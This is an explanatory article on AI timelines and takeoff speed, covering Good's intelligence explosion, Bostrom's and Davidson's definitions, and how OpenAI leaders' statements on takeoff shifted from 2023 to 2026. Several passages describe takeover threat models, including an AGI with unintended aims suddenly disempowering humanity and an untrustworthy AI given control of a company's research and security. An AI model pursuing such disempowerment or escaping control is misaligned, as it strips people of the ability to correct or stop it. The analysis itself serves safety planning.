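# Short timelines and slow takeoff: what AI leaders and researchers say about the speed of the transition to advanced AI, and what it means for safety planning

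## What timelines and takeoff speed mean

People most often describe how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive in terms of timelines and takeoff speed. A timeline is the length of time until AI reaches some named level of ability. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a starting level, usually around that of a human, to far above it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could come soon or far in the future, and that the step from the first AGI to its more powerful successors could be slow or fast. Many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

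Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do almost any mental work a capable person can, but definitions vary. An OpenAI essay described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) prefer a definition that is easier to measure: systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Most timelines run from today to AGI, and most takeoffs from AGI to superintelligence, but some authors choose other end points, which changes their estimates.

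Altman's four cases look like this:

| | Slow takeoff (years) | Fast takeoff (months or less) |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** (AGI within a few years) | AI soon matches capable people but needs several more years to leave them far behind, so people use each generation, and find its faults, before the next one comes. | A company builds AGI within a few years, sets it to work on AI research, and has superintelligence months later, before any legislature has responded to the AGI. |
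| **Long timeline** (AGI decades away) | AGI takes until the middle of the century and superintelligence some years more, which leaves decades for safety research before the difficult period begins. | Progress crawls for decades while chips get cheaper and pile up, until one discovery puts them all to use and AI goes from human level to far beyond it in weeks. |

Timelines and takeoff speed are logically independent. Someone can expect AGI next year followed by a slow takeoff, or AGI in fifty years followed by a takeoff that lasts only a week. Sarma and colleagues point out that even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario with very short timelines, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

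Altman thought the rows and columns were connected in practice, because shorter timelines would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump. This causal claim could be wrong even if the table is a good one. He also ranked the cases by safety without saying which was likely, so a person can agree with his ranking and still expect an outcome other than the safest one. In the essay, he wrote that a transition might start slowly but that he expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly", which would move the takeoff from the left column to the right.

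### From Good's argument to Bostrom's durations

The idea that machines might quickly go from matching people to surpassing them is about as old as the computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that once machine thinking had started it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a human baby, then, for a little more money, of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" then.

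The version that people still quote is Good's, from 1965. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine", in the passage quoted on the website organism.earth, as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some quotations leave out that condition, but Vernor Vinge kept it in the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge thought Good had captured the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not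 be humankind's tool.

Today people usually call Good's loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. "Intelligence explosion" now tends to mean one possible result of the loop, an acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. Good's argument establishes much less about speed than the word "explosion" suggests. If each redesign took ten years, the loop would still fit Good's description, but it wouldn't be an explosion in the current sense. The gains could also shrink. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement.

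Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error doesn't affect his argument about takeoff, because timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. In Bostrom's account, the duration determines how people could respond. A slow takeoff would leave time to train new experts, try one approach after another and negotiate treaties. During a moderate one, people could apply existing institutions and tools to the problem but could hardly build new ones. In a fast one, everything would depend on preparations already made.

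Bostrom also gave the loop a simple form, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. If recalcitrance is constant and a fixed team of humans supplies the effort, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. From then on, the effort grows with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance is still constant, each year's gain is proportional to the level already reached, so growth is exponential. Growth is faster than that if recalcitrance falls, and linear again if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The speed of takeoff therefore depends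 on how hard each improvement is compared with the last one, which the formula doesn't specify.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably be low around human level, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. The guide questions his assumption that crossover is close, or that growth will be explosive even before it. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If its employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the improvement saves 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is real but far too weak to notice. AI that does a large share of AI research would create a much stronger loop, so that share is one of the most useful things to measure.

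### How slow is slow?

Later writers have applied Bostrom's labels to different durations. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used "fast" for months, weeks or days and "slow" for years or decades. Other writers use "hard" to mean fast and "soft" to mean slow. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) applies "soft" to a transition of perhaps many months or years. By November 2026, the durations had shrunk further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models laboratories racing one another, uses a baseline of 18 months for a takeoff at full speed and describes 36 months as "a slow case".

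| | Fast | In between | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Minutes to days | Months to years | Decades to centuries |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Days to months | | Years or decades |
| *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff* | Minutes to days | | Many months or years |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | | 18 months (baseline) | 36 months |

The 36-month figure counts as slow because forecasters now expect faster progress. The AI Futures Model, a widely used forecasting model, has published medians of 9 to 18 months for the same stretch of progress. Its 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so much longer takeoffs remain possible under the model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which also uses 18 months, defines the stretch as beginning with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ending with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In that paper,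 "full speed" means that a laboratory puts half of its computing power into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety.

Many people who say "slow takeoff" mean one that lasts between one year and a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Altman's essay gives no duration. The difference in meaning matters for the safety claim because a reader who takes "slow" in Bostrom's sense will expect time for treaties and a new generation of experts, and three years may not be enough for either. Some people still expect a takeoff closer to Bostrom's slow scale. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position, on which a decade or more might separate AI that fully automates research and development from superintelligence, because improvements get harder to find or because hardware and data limit progress.

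### Speed is not the same as continuity

"Slow" is often also used to mean that progress is continuous, with no sudden jumps above the earlier trend. Progress that has such jumps is discontinuous. Either kind can be fast or slow. An ability that doubles every month improves continuously, yet after a year it is about 4,000 times its starting value. A single breakthrough might lift AI well above trend overnight and be followed by ten years of very little progress.

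In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, who had used "slow takeoff" for the continuous view and came to regret it, compared such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest. The face is gradual and continuous, in that any point on it is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Alexander was explaining a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within about a year after that. Progress in this model is continuous but too fast for most legislation to keep up.

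Alexander also pointed out an oddity in the term "slow takeoff." If two worlds reach human-level AI on the same day, one by a smooth climb and the other by a sudden leap from far below, the smooth world has more capable AI at every point before that day. People who expect a slow takeoff may therefore be the ones who expect AI to disrupt things earlier, with weaker systems changing the economy before anyone has AGI.

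Continuity affects whether there will be warnings of safety problems, since in a continuous takeoff weaker systems should show milder versions of the problems that stronger ones will have. Speed affects how long people have to act on those warnings. A continuous but fast takeoff could provide plenty of warnings and almost no time to use them. Altman's argument for a slow takeoff relies on learning from experience, which requires both warnings and time.

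The pace of change outside the laboratory is a third thing that people sometimes include in takeoff speed. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff* says that takeoff speed refers to the AI systems' level of intelligence, not to the changes people see around them. Sarma and colleagues likewise separate takeoff from diffusion, the spread of achieved abilities through the economy. A fast takeoff could happen with slow diffusion, which is an uncomfortable possibility because abilities could increase quickly inside a company while the economy looked much the same to outsiders.

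### What could settle the question

No one has observed a takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, so all the evidence about its speed is indirect. Different kinds of evidence are useful for different purposes.

- Public statements by the leaders of AI companies reveal what people with inside knowledge say they expect, and when they change their minds. The same people have money and reputations riding on the answer, so a statement is weak evidence that the expectation is correct.
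- Theoretical arguments, of which Good's is the model, can establish what follows from an assumption. They cannot establish the assumption.
- The historical record can show how often technologies have jumped above trend and how long they took to spread. American factories, for instance, waited two to four decades for electricity to raise productivity across the sector. History has no example of a technology that did its own research.
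- Mathematical models turn assumptions into durations and expose the ones that matter most. Sarma and colleagues warn that in Davidson's model a few uncertain parameters, such as how quickly AI can take over research tasks, dominate the output.
- Measurements inside AI companies come closest to observing the feedback loop itself. The companies own most of the data, however, and a rising share of automated research does not prove faster progress: more automation may simply be what it takes to keep up the existing pace.
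- Surveys, prediction markets and other forecasts record what informed people believe, and events eventually score them. Survey answers can shift by decades with the wording of the question, and a good record on short-range questions may not carry over to an event without precedent.

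## How the choice of starting point changes the measured speed

Two people can agree about what AI will be able to do in every month of the next decade and still disagree about whether the takeoff will be slow. If one starts counting when AI can do a fifth of the economy's mental work and the other when it can do all of it, the second will report a faster takeoff.

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) describes technological progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An ability that doubles every six months fits this description exactly. From any month, it grows sixteenfold over the next two years, which makes all earlier progress look small. Since no month stands out as the beginning, writers measure from a milestone, and they have chosen very different ones.

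### Four definitions of takeoff

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test for slow takeoff, which the research group AI Impacts quotes alongside Bostrom's categories. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The test uses the order of these doublings to decide whether takeoff is slow, but it doesn't measure how long takeoff lasts.

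In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson turned Christiano's test into a number by dividing each doubling time by the next. If world output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Because the ratio has no unit of time, a change that took four centuries can count as more abrupt than a slow AI takeoff. In Davidson's historical figures, the world economy's doubling time fell from about 539 years around 1500 to 33 years by 1913, with ratios between 2.4 and 2.7.

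For most purposes Davidson prefers a measure of what AI can do. In the summary that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, he defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100 percent. The terms have specific meanings:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include working out why a pipe leaks and deciding what to do next, but not the physical turning of the wrench.
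- Each task counts in proportion to what people earned while doing it in 2020. If a tenth of all pay went to people writing reports, report-writing would make up 10 percent of the total.
- "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the necessary engineering and changes to their work, and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority.
- "Automate" requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. An AI that writes excellent emails can perform that task, but if there are only enough chips to run one copy, it can't automate the world's email.

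Davidson says the 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary. AI might pass 5 percent through a few isolated successes, such as driving, and by 50 percent it might already have transformed the economy. He estimates that AI at the 20 percent mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, which is a fifth of the roughly $50 trillion, or half of world output, that pays for human labour. This estimate assumes organisations use AI wherever it is profitable, so AI can reach the 20 percent mark well before the gains appear in any statistics.

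Forecasters who worry most about recursive self-improvement tend to measure from a later point, when AI takes over AI research, until superintelligence. The exact starting point still varies. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the takeoff in the *AI 2027* scenario began with the full automation of coding. Coding is only part of research, since someone still has to choose the experiments and interpret them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a more demanding milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

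Altman's 2023 essay measures takeoff from a still later point, "the initial AGI", as quoted in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. The essay doesn't set a definite end point, because it doesn't specify how powerful AGI's successors must be. It also describes the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which makes the starting point hard to date too.

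### One trajectory, several speeds

The dates below are invented, and serve only to show how much the choice matters.

| Milestone (invented) | Date | Time left until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks | January 2026 | 4.5 years |
| AI does all AI research | January 2029 | 18 months |
| AGI | October 2029 | 9 months |
| Superintelligence | July 2030 | |

The takeoff in this world lasts 4.5 years, 18 months or 9 months, depending on the starting point. Davidson's own measure stops at 100 percent of tasks, so it gives three years and nine months if there are enough chips in October 2029 to replace every worker. The starting point in *AI 2027* would give 30 months if AI had taken over all coding in January 2028.

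Cotton-Barratt and Ord used "slow" for takeoffs that last years and "fast" for those that last months. This takeoff would be slow by their definitions if measured from January 2026 and fast if measured from October 2029. It would be moderate by Bostrom's definition from either starting point.

Suppose an adviser tells a minister that takeoff will last four and a half years, and the minister decides to wait until AI is doing AI research before drafting a law about it. By then three years will have passed, leaving 18 months to draft the law and put it into effect. A minister told that takeoff will last nine months might make the opposite mistake and conclude that there will be no time to learn anything, although nearly four years of increasingly capable AI come first.

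### The economic test and present growth

To double in four years, world output must grow about 19 percent a year, since 1.19 to the fourth power is about 2. To double in eight years, it must grow about 9 percent a year. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, output would double in about 23 years.

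Takeoff has not begun by Christiano's economic test, which concerns world output. Altman's June 2025 statement that it had begun is compatible with this, because he was describing what AI systems could do and how they were helping researchers.

Ordinary growth today is also weak evidence that extraordinary growth is far away. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI can do anything a human worker can, so total output is human output plus AI output. AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI goes from producing as much as humans to producing three times as much. If human output also grows by 3 percent a year, total output grows by about 4, 6, 11, 24 and 53 percent in the five years before the doubling, and then by more than 100 percent.

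Under Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff, because output more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Growth would be only a little above the present world rate in one year, and five years later the economy would be doubling annually. The example leaves out physical limits, such as the need for building materials, which could make the rise much gentler. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited mental labour would raise world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stayed fixed.

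The test can also classify the invented trajectory above as either slow or fast, because the trajectory gives dates for AI milestones but doesn't specify economic growth. Suppose businesses adopt each new system quickly, and world output grows by 3, 10, 25 and 45 percent in the four years from 2026 to 2029. Output doubles over those years. If it then doubles again within 2030, the takeoff is slow. Suppose instead that regulation and caution hold growth at 3 percent until the end of 2030, and that superintelligence then finds ways round them and output doubles during 2031. This takeoff is fast, although AI reached every milestone on the same day in both versions.

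Davidson also suggests timing the rise in annual growth from 5 percent to 20 percent. That gives a duration in years, which is easier to grasp than a ratio. But growth of 20 percent a year means doubling in about four years, so the measured period would end at roughly the stage where Christiano's test begins to detect a slow takeoff.

### Where takeoff ends

The end point can change the measured speed as much as the starting point does. Davidson stops at AI that can do everything because he thinks such AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it had that aim. If he is right, planners who measure the time to superintelligence will overestimate how long they have to prepare. In the invented trajectory, automated AI research comes 18 months before superintelligence but only nine months before AGI, so a safety team that expected to have 18 months would have half that.

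The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. Davidson reserves the word for AI that surpasses people by a very wide margin. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the usual meaning as AI that can do approximately everything better than "you", which AGI might come close to achieving on its first day. As another possible end point, Davidson suggests the year in which the world could run 10 billion AGIs, as a sign that AI's combined mental capacity significantly exceeds humanity's. A chip shortage would delay that year even if each AI were already brilliant.

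Mowshowitz lists several other events people might be timing, including the first impact on the physical world, the moment humans effectively drop out of AI research, and a visible takeover by AI. The most useful of these for safety planning is probably the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. It could come before superintelligence, for instance if a company gave an untrustworthy AI control of its research and security. Nobody could reliably predict when it would come, and people might not recognise it when it passed.

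### Ability, release and economic effect

Even with the start and end points fixed, the speed depends on what is measured. A company may have its most capable AI months before it sells anything comparable, and its products may be on sale years before their economic effects appear. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society, and attribute much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to confusion between them.

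Suppose the company in the invented trajectory keeps its AI researcher to itself in January 2029 and releases nothing new until April 2030. Its staff see 18 months of rapid progress, while its customers get three months' notice of superintelligence. Its released products would also show a sudden jump, even though progress inside the company was smooth. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes a two-company version of this problem, in which one company holds back a system, another later releases something similar, and the delay makes progress in publicly used abilities less continuous.

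Davidson calls the growth of AI's abilities "capabilities takeoff" and the growth of its effects "impact takeoff", and argues that either can be faster. Impact takeoff is slower if abilities grow rapidly but regulation and other bottlenecks take decades to overcome, and faster if advanced systems spread more quickly than early ones did. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until an AGI with unintended aims suddenly disempowers humanity, with no earlier sign in growth statistics.

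Davidson thinks the speed of impact is probably the more important question and the harder one to forecast. Economic output has the large advantage that governments already measure it, and it tends to rise and fall with military power and technological progress. Nobody has a straightforward way to measure the share of all cognitive tasks that AI can perform, and Davidson acknowledges that most of his measures of ability come from a growth model and have no direct real-world test. Measures of ability would give the earliest warning but are the hardest to take. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has dangerous abilities.

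### Is the dispute only verbal?

The choice of starting point matters because few planners work from a complete forecast. They hear that takeoff will last "a few years" and ask whether their own task fits into that time, and the answer depends on which years are meant. If two people gave the same probability to every event on every date, they would disagree only about words, and they should take the same precautions whether or not they called the takeoff slow.

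For a labour ministry, the relevant speed is how fast AI affects the economy. Davidson's 20 percent mark can indicate that large changes have become profitable, but the number of people who need retraining depends on what employers do. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend basing workforce policy on observed effects on jobs and productivity, and safety and security measures on what AI can do.

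The security team at an AI company needs to track what AI systems can do inside the company and have protections in place before AI takes over the research. An economic test would be almost useless for this, because automated research could run for months without visibly affecting world output. Sarma and colleagues suggest an earlier warning sign. If AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, they say, planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines.

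Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, need to measure a different period. Davidson expects their work to be most useful on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. In the invented trajectory, if systems become similar enough in January 2029 and dangerous in October, when AGI arrives, the researchers have nine months, however much world output has grown by then.

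Legislators are in the hardest position because they usually need evidence that the public can see. If the company releases nothing until April 2030 and the danger arrived with AGI the previous October, the public evidence comes six months too late. A requirement to report internal abilities to the government could make evidence available earlier without changing the speed of AI progress. Altman's span from AGI to its successors indicates only how long people would have to learn from AGI itself, not how much they could learn from weaker systems beforehand.

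Better definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Christiano and Davidson differed even when they used the same measure, the ratio of one doubling time of world output to the next. In 2017 Christiano's best guess was a ratio of about 2, meaning each doubling would take about half as long as the one before. Davidson expected a ratio of 3 or 4 for a couple of doublings, and put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20 percent. At a ratio above 8, an economy that had just taken eight years to double would double again in less than one year.

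## Public statements by OpenAI's leaders, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023 Sam Altman expected a slow takeoff. By December 2026 he was calling for limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. He has said that he now expects a faster takeoff than he used to. But over the same years he also changed what he meant by AGI, superintelligence and the start of takeoff, so it is hard to tell how much his expectations changed.

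### 2023: a slow takeoff, expected and hoped for

Altman discussed the same four cases with the journalist Connie Loizos a month before his February 2023 essay. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he said he thought "we're heading to" a short timeline with a slow takeoff, which he also considered the safest case and the one he most hoped for. The essay repeated the safety ranking but not the forecast.

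Altman told Loizos that the arrival of AGI would be "much blurrier" than people thought, and that people would have "hugely different opinions" about when to declare it achieved. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*. Because people disagree about whether AGI exists, a takeoff that starts at AGI has no agreed starting date.

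"Slow" described only the transition, not what would follow. Altman told Loizos that the best case he could imagine was one in which AI systems discover more in a year than humanity had in seventy thousand years.

In March 2023, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Altman put durations on fast and slow takeoffs, which his essay had not done. He asked Fridman to suppose that the takeoff starts either next year or in 20 years, and then lasts either one year or ten, though he said the longer figure could just as well be five. On this scale, a slow takeoff lasts five to ten years and a fast one about a year. He called a short timeline with a slow takeoff "the most likely good world". This was a weaker claim than the one he made in January, because a bad world could still be more likely. He said he was "very afraid of the fast takeoffs" and that OpenAI weighted its decisions towards a short timeline with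 a slow takeoff, which made a slow takeoff one of the company's planning assumptions.

In another conversation that year, an interviewer asked whether AI was close to improving itself so rapidly that it would run away. Altman said he expected no clear boundary. He thought AI would help with more and more of the work of improving AI, but that humans would still be driving it "for a long time". He said he had never believed in a takeoff of one day or one month, and in 2023 he also spoke of a "very slow takeoff". Ruling out a one-month takeoff does not rule out one of 18 months, which many forecasters now treat as normal. He also did not say how long "a long time" was, which makes his remark about human control of the research less informative.

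Even then he thought the change would feel fast to everyone else. In WNYC Studios' *The Creator of ChatGPT on the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with David Remnick of *The New Yorker*, he sympathised with people frightened by the amount of change ahead and its "compressed timeframe".

### A lower bar for AGI and a faster takeoff

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, Altman expects "quite capable" systems by the end of the decade and possibly somewhat sooner. This timeline is vague and doesn't include how fast AI would advance afterwards.

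That December, at a *New York Times* conference, Altman said that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and would matter much less. He added that many of the safety concerns that OpenAI and others had raised do not come "at the AGI moment". The Verge's headline, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, is fair. In 2023 OpenAI had written that AGI could "elevate humanity", but Altman was now saying that the world could reach it and mostly carry on as before. Lowering the bar lengthens the takeoff because it moves the starting point earlier.

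A few weeks later, however, Altman told the psychologist Adam Grant in a January 2025 interview that a fast takeoff seemed "more possible" to him than it had a couple of years before. By fast he meant a few years rather than a decade. The lower bar for AGI can't explain this change, since it alone would have made the takeoff look slower. Unless he used different definitions in the two interviews, he had changed his mind about the pace.

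It is unclear how much he had changed his view, because "more possible" could describe a rise from 5 to 10 percent or from 30 to 60. On the scale he gave Fridman, a three-year takeoff would have fallen between the fast and slow cases, but in 2025 he called it fast. The change in his wording from "slow" to "fast" therefore makes his view seem to have moved further than it did.

### "The Gentle Singularity"

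In June 2025 Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity* by saying that "the takeoff has started". His 2023 essay had measured takeoff from the first AGI, but he now counted from tools that help human researchers work faster. He wrote that scientists were already telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times as productive, and that some of that work went into building better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without human help.

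Altman then said that the loop would be stronger, and progress would obviously go at a different rate, if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year or in a month. The first is a tenfold speed-up and the second is 120-fold, which is about the difference between a takeoff that governments could follow and one they could not. He didn't choose between them. He also described a physical loop, in which people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and the robots then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. This too was conditional, and he didn't say when the first million robots would be built.

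Most of the essay is about how all this would feel, and he expected it to feel gradual. In the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but society would get richer quickly and adjust its social contract a little at a time. "If history is any guide", he wrote, people would find new things to do and want, as they did after the industrial revolution.

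Research could be fast while daily life stays fairly ordinary, since AI's abilities can grow faster than their effects. But how gentle the transition is depends on how well people can adapt. The essay's evidence that they can adapt is the industrial revolution, which took decades, and the few years before 2025, when most people got used to AI after some initial shock. Neither period included anything like a decade's research in a month, so both are weak evidence about how people would cope with that.

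The essay also included some testable forecasts. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that "can figure out novel insights", and it did. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each used AI to find mathematical weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Altman was less sure about robots that do real-world tasks, which he thought might come in 2027.

### Target dates for an automated researcher

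Altman has also set a lower bar for superintelligence than the usual definition. In September 2025, he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans can't make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence to him. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports this remark and his statement that he would be very surprised if by 2030 no models could do things that people cannot. An AI could meet this bar by proving theorems that no mathematician can, yet still be poor at deciding which drug trial to fund. If such an AI counts as a superintelligence, the takeoff ends sooner.

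On a livestream the next month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. Altman called the second system a "legitimate AI researcher". It would handle entire research projects by itself, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025).

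OpenAI's targets of an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028 are its most useful statements about speed because they can be checked on specific dates. Many forecasters start measuring takeoff only when AI takes over AI research, so for them March 2028 is closer to the start of takeoff, and the 18 months between the targets don't measure its length. OpenAI didn't give a date for what comes after the automated researcher.

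### 2026: "a faster takeoff than I originally thought"

In an interview in India in early 2026, Altman said he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". This is his plainest admission that his view had changed, because he compared his current expectation with his earlier one. He didn't say when he had held the earlier view. If he meant 2023, he had then expected a takeoff of five to ten years, so four years would count as faster. If he meant January 2025, when he already thought a takeoff could take a small number of years, he must have now expected quite a short one.

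On 29 April, Altman appeared at a conference held by the payments company Stripe. The host said that Stripe had "kind of arbitrarily" decided that the singularity began on 1 January, which made this day 119. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), Altman replies that it does feel "like we are somehow in the takeoff" and accepts the count as a reasonable guess. He explains that the models became very good around the turn of the year, especially at writing code, and that each week now feels a little different from the last. The exchange was banter on a stage, but Altman had announced the start of the takeoff ten months earlier and didn't object to the later date.

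OpenAI published two long pieces on 6 September. In the first, *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had met its target for a research intern, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used its own measurements to judge whether it had met the target, and people still stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. It kept March 2028 as the target for the automated researcher. It also wrote that rapid recursive self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue, and that nobody at OpenAI yet knew how to get all the way there safely.

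The second was *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki recalled a night in mid-2023 when the company's first results on training models to reason convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. About three years later, he strongly expected, based on internal results, that the recent pace "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". If development continued on its current path, he wrote, the next few years would probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", and the systems would increasingly drive their own development.

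Pachocki's claim was about what "could" happen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a commentary with the same title as the essay, restated it as an expectation of recursive self-improvement in a few years, which is a natural reading but stronger than what Pachocki wrote (Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*). Pachocki's forecast for the next few years also assumed that nobody slows development down, though in the same essay he urged laboratories and governments to do so. He expected the present pace to last until AI improves itself, and gave no figure for the pace after that. Since he attributes most progress to growing computing power, his forecast probably depends on OpenAI continuing to get much more of it.

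Altman's next major statement came on 6 December 2026, on a podcast by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he agreed with people in San Francisco that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He said that with enough computing power and some way of learning from results, the next generation of models would invent things that had been impossible to invent before, which might be new chips or perhaps space elevators. He called himself a natural accelerationist but said he had concluded, with regret, that laboratories need common limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed limits the week before.

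In the same interview, he said he was not very confident that "we push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and nothing goes wrong for people. He also said that AI might make so many things cheap that GDP would fall while people lived much better (Sanders 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). If official output figures did fall, Christiano's economic test would never detect a takeoff, although statisticians who corrected properly for lower prices should see some of the gain.

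In 2025 Altman had used the industrial revolution to argue that people would adapt. But in the December interview he said that AI had sped up discovery so much that history was no longer a reliable guide, according to the introduction to 凤凰网's Chinese translation, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026).

### Changes of belief and changes of definition

| Date | Start point | End point | Speed |
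|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (Altman) | AGI | Not stated | Slow is five to ten years, fast is one |
| January 2025 (Altman) | Not stated | Not stated | "A small number of years" has become more possible |
| June 2025 (Altman) | Tools that speed up research, already in use | Superintelligence | Gradual in daily life, open for research |
| October 2025 (Pachocki, Altman) | Research intern, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher, March 2028 | 18 months |
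| Early 2026 (Altman) | Not stated | Not stated | Faster than he originally thought |
| September 2026 (Pachocki) | Present systems | Recursive self-improvement | Could come at the current pace |
| December 2026 (Altman) | Not stated | The singularity | It is about to begin |

No two rows have the same stated start and end points, so the last column isn't a single series of estimates. Descriptions of the event itself also vary. Altman wrote in June 2025 that humanity was "past the event horizon", accepted in April 2026 that the singularity was 119 days old, and said in December that it had not quite begun. Stanciuc describes the singularity as the point where AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow. That point depends on the people as much as on the AI, and some people lose track earlier than others.

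The milestone OpenAI talks about has changed too. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that both September pieces were about recursive self-improvement, and that one used the abbreviation RSI without explaining it. "I think it's their new AGI", Willison (2026) wrote. A company can more easily measure the share of its research done by AI than decide whether a system is generally intelligent. But a report that recursive self-improvement is near can't confirm or refute an old forecast about AGI.

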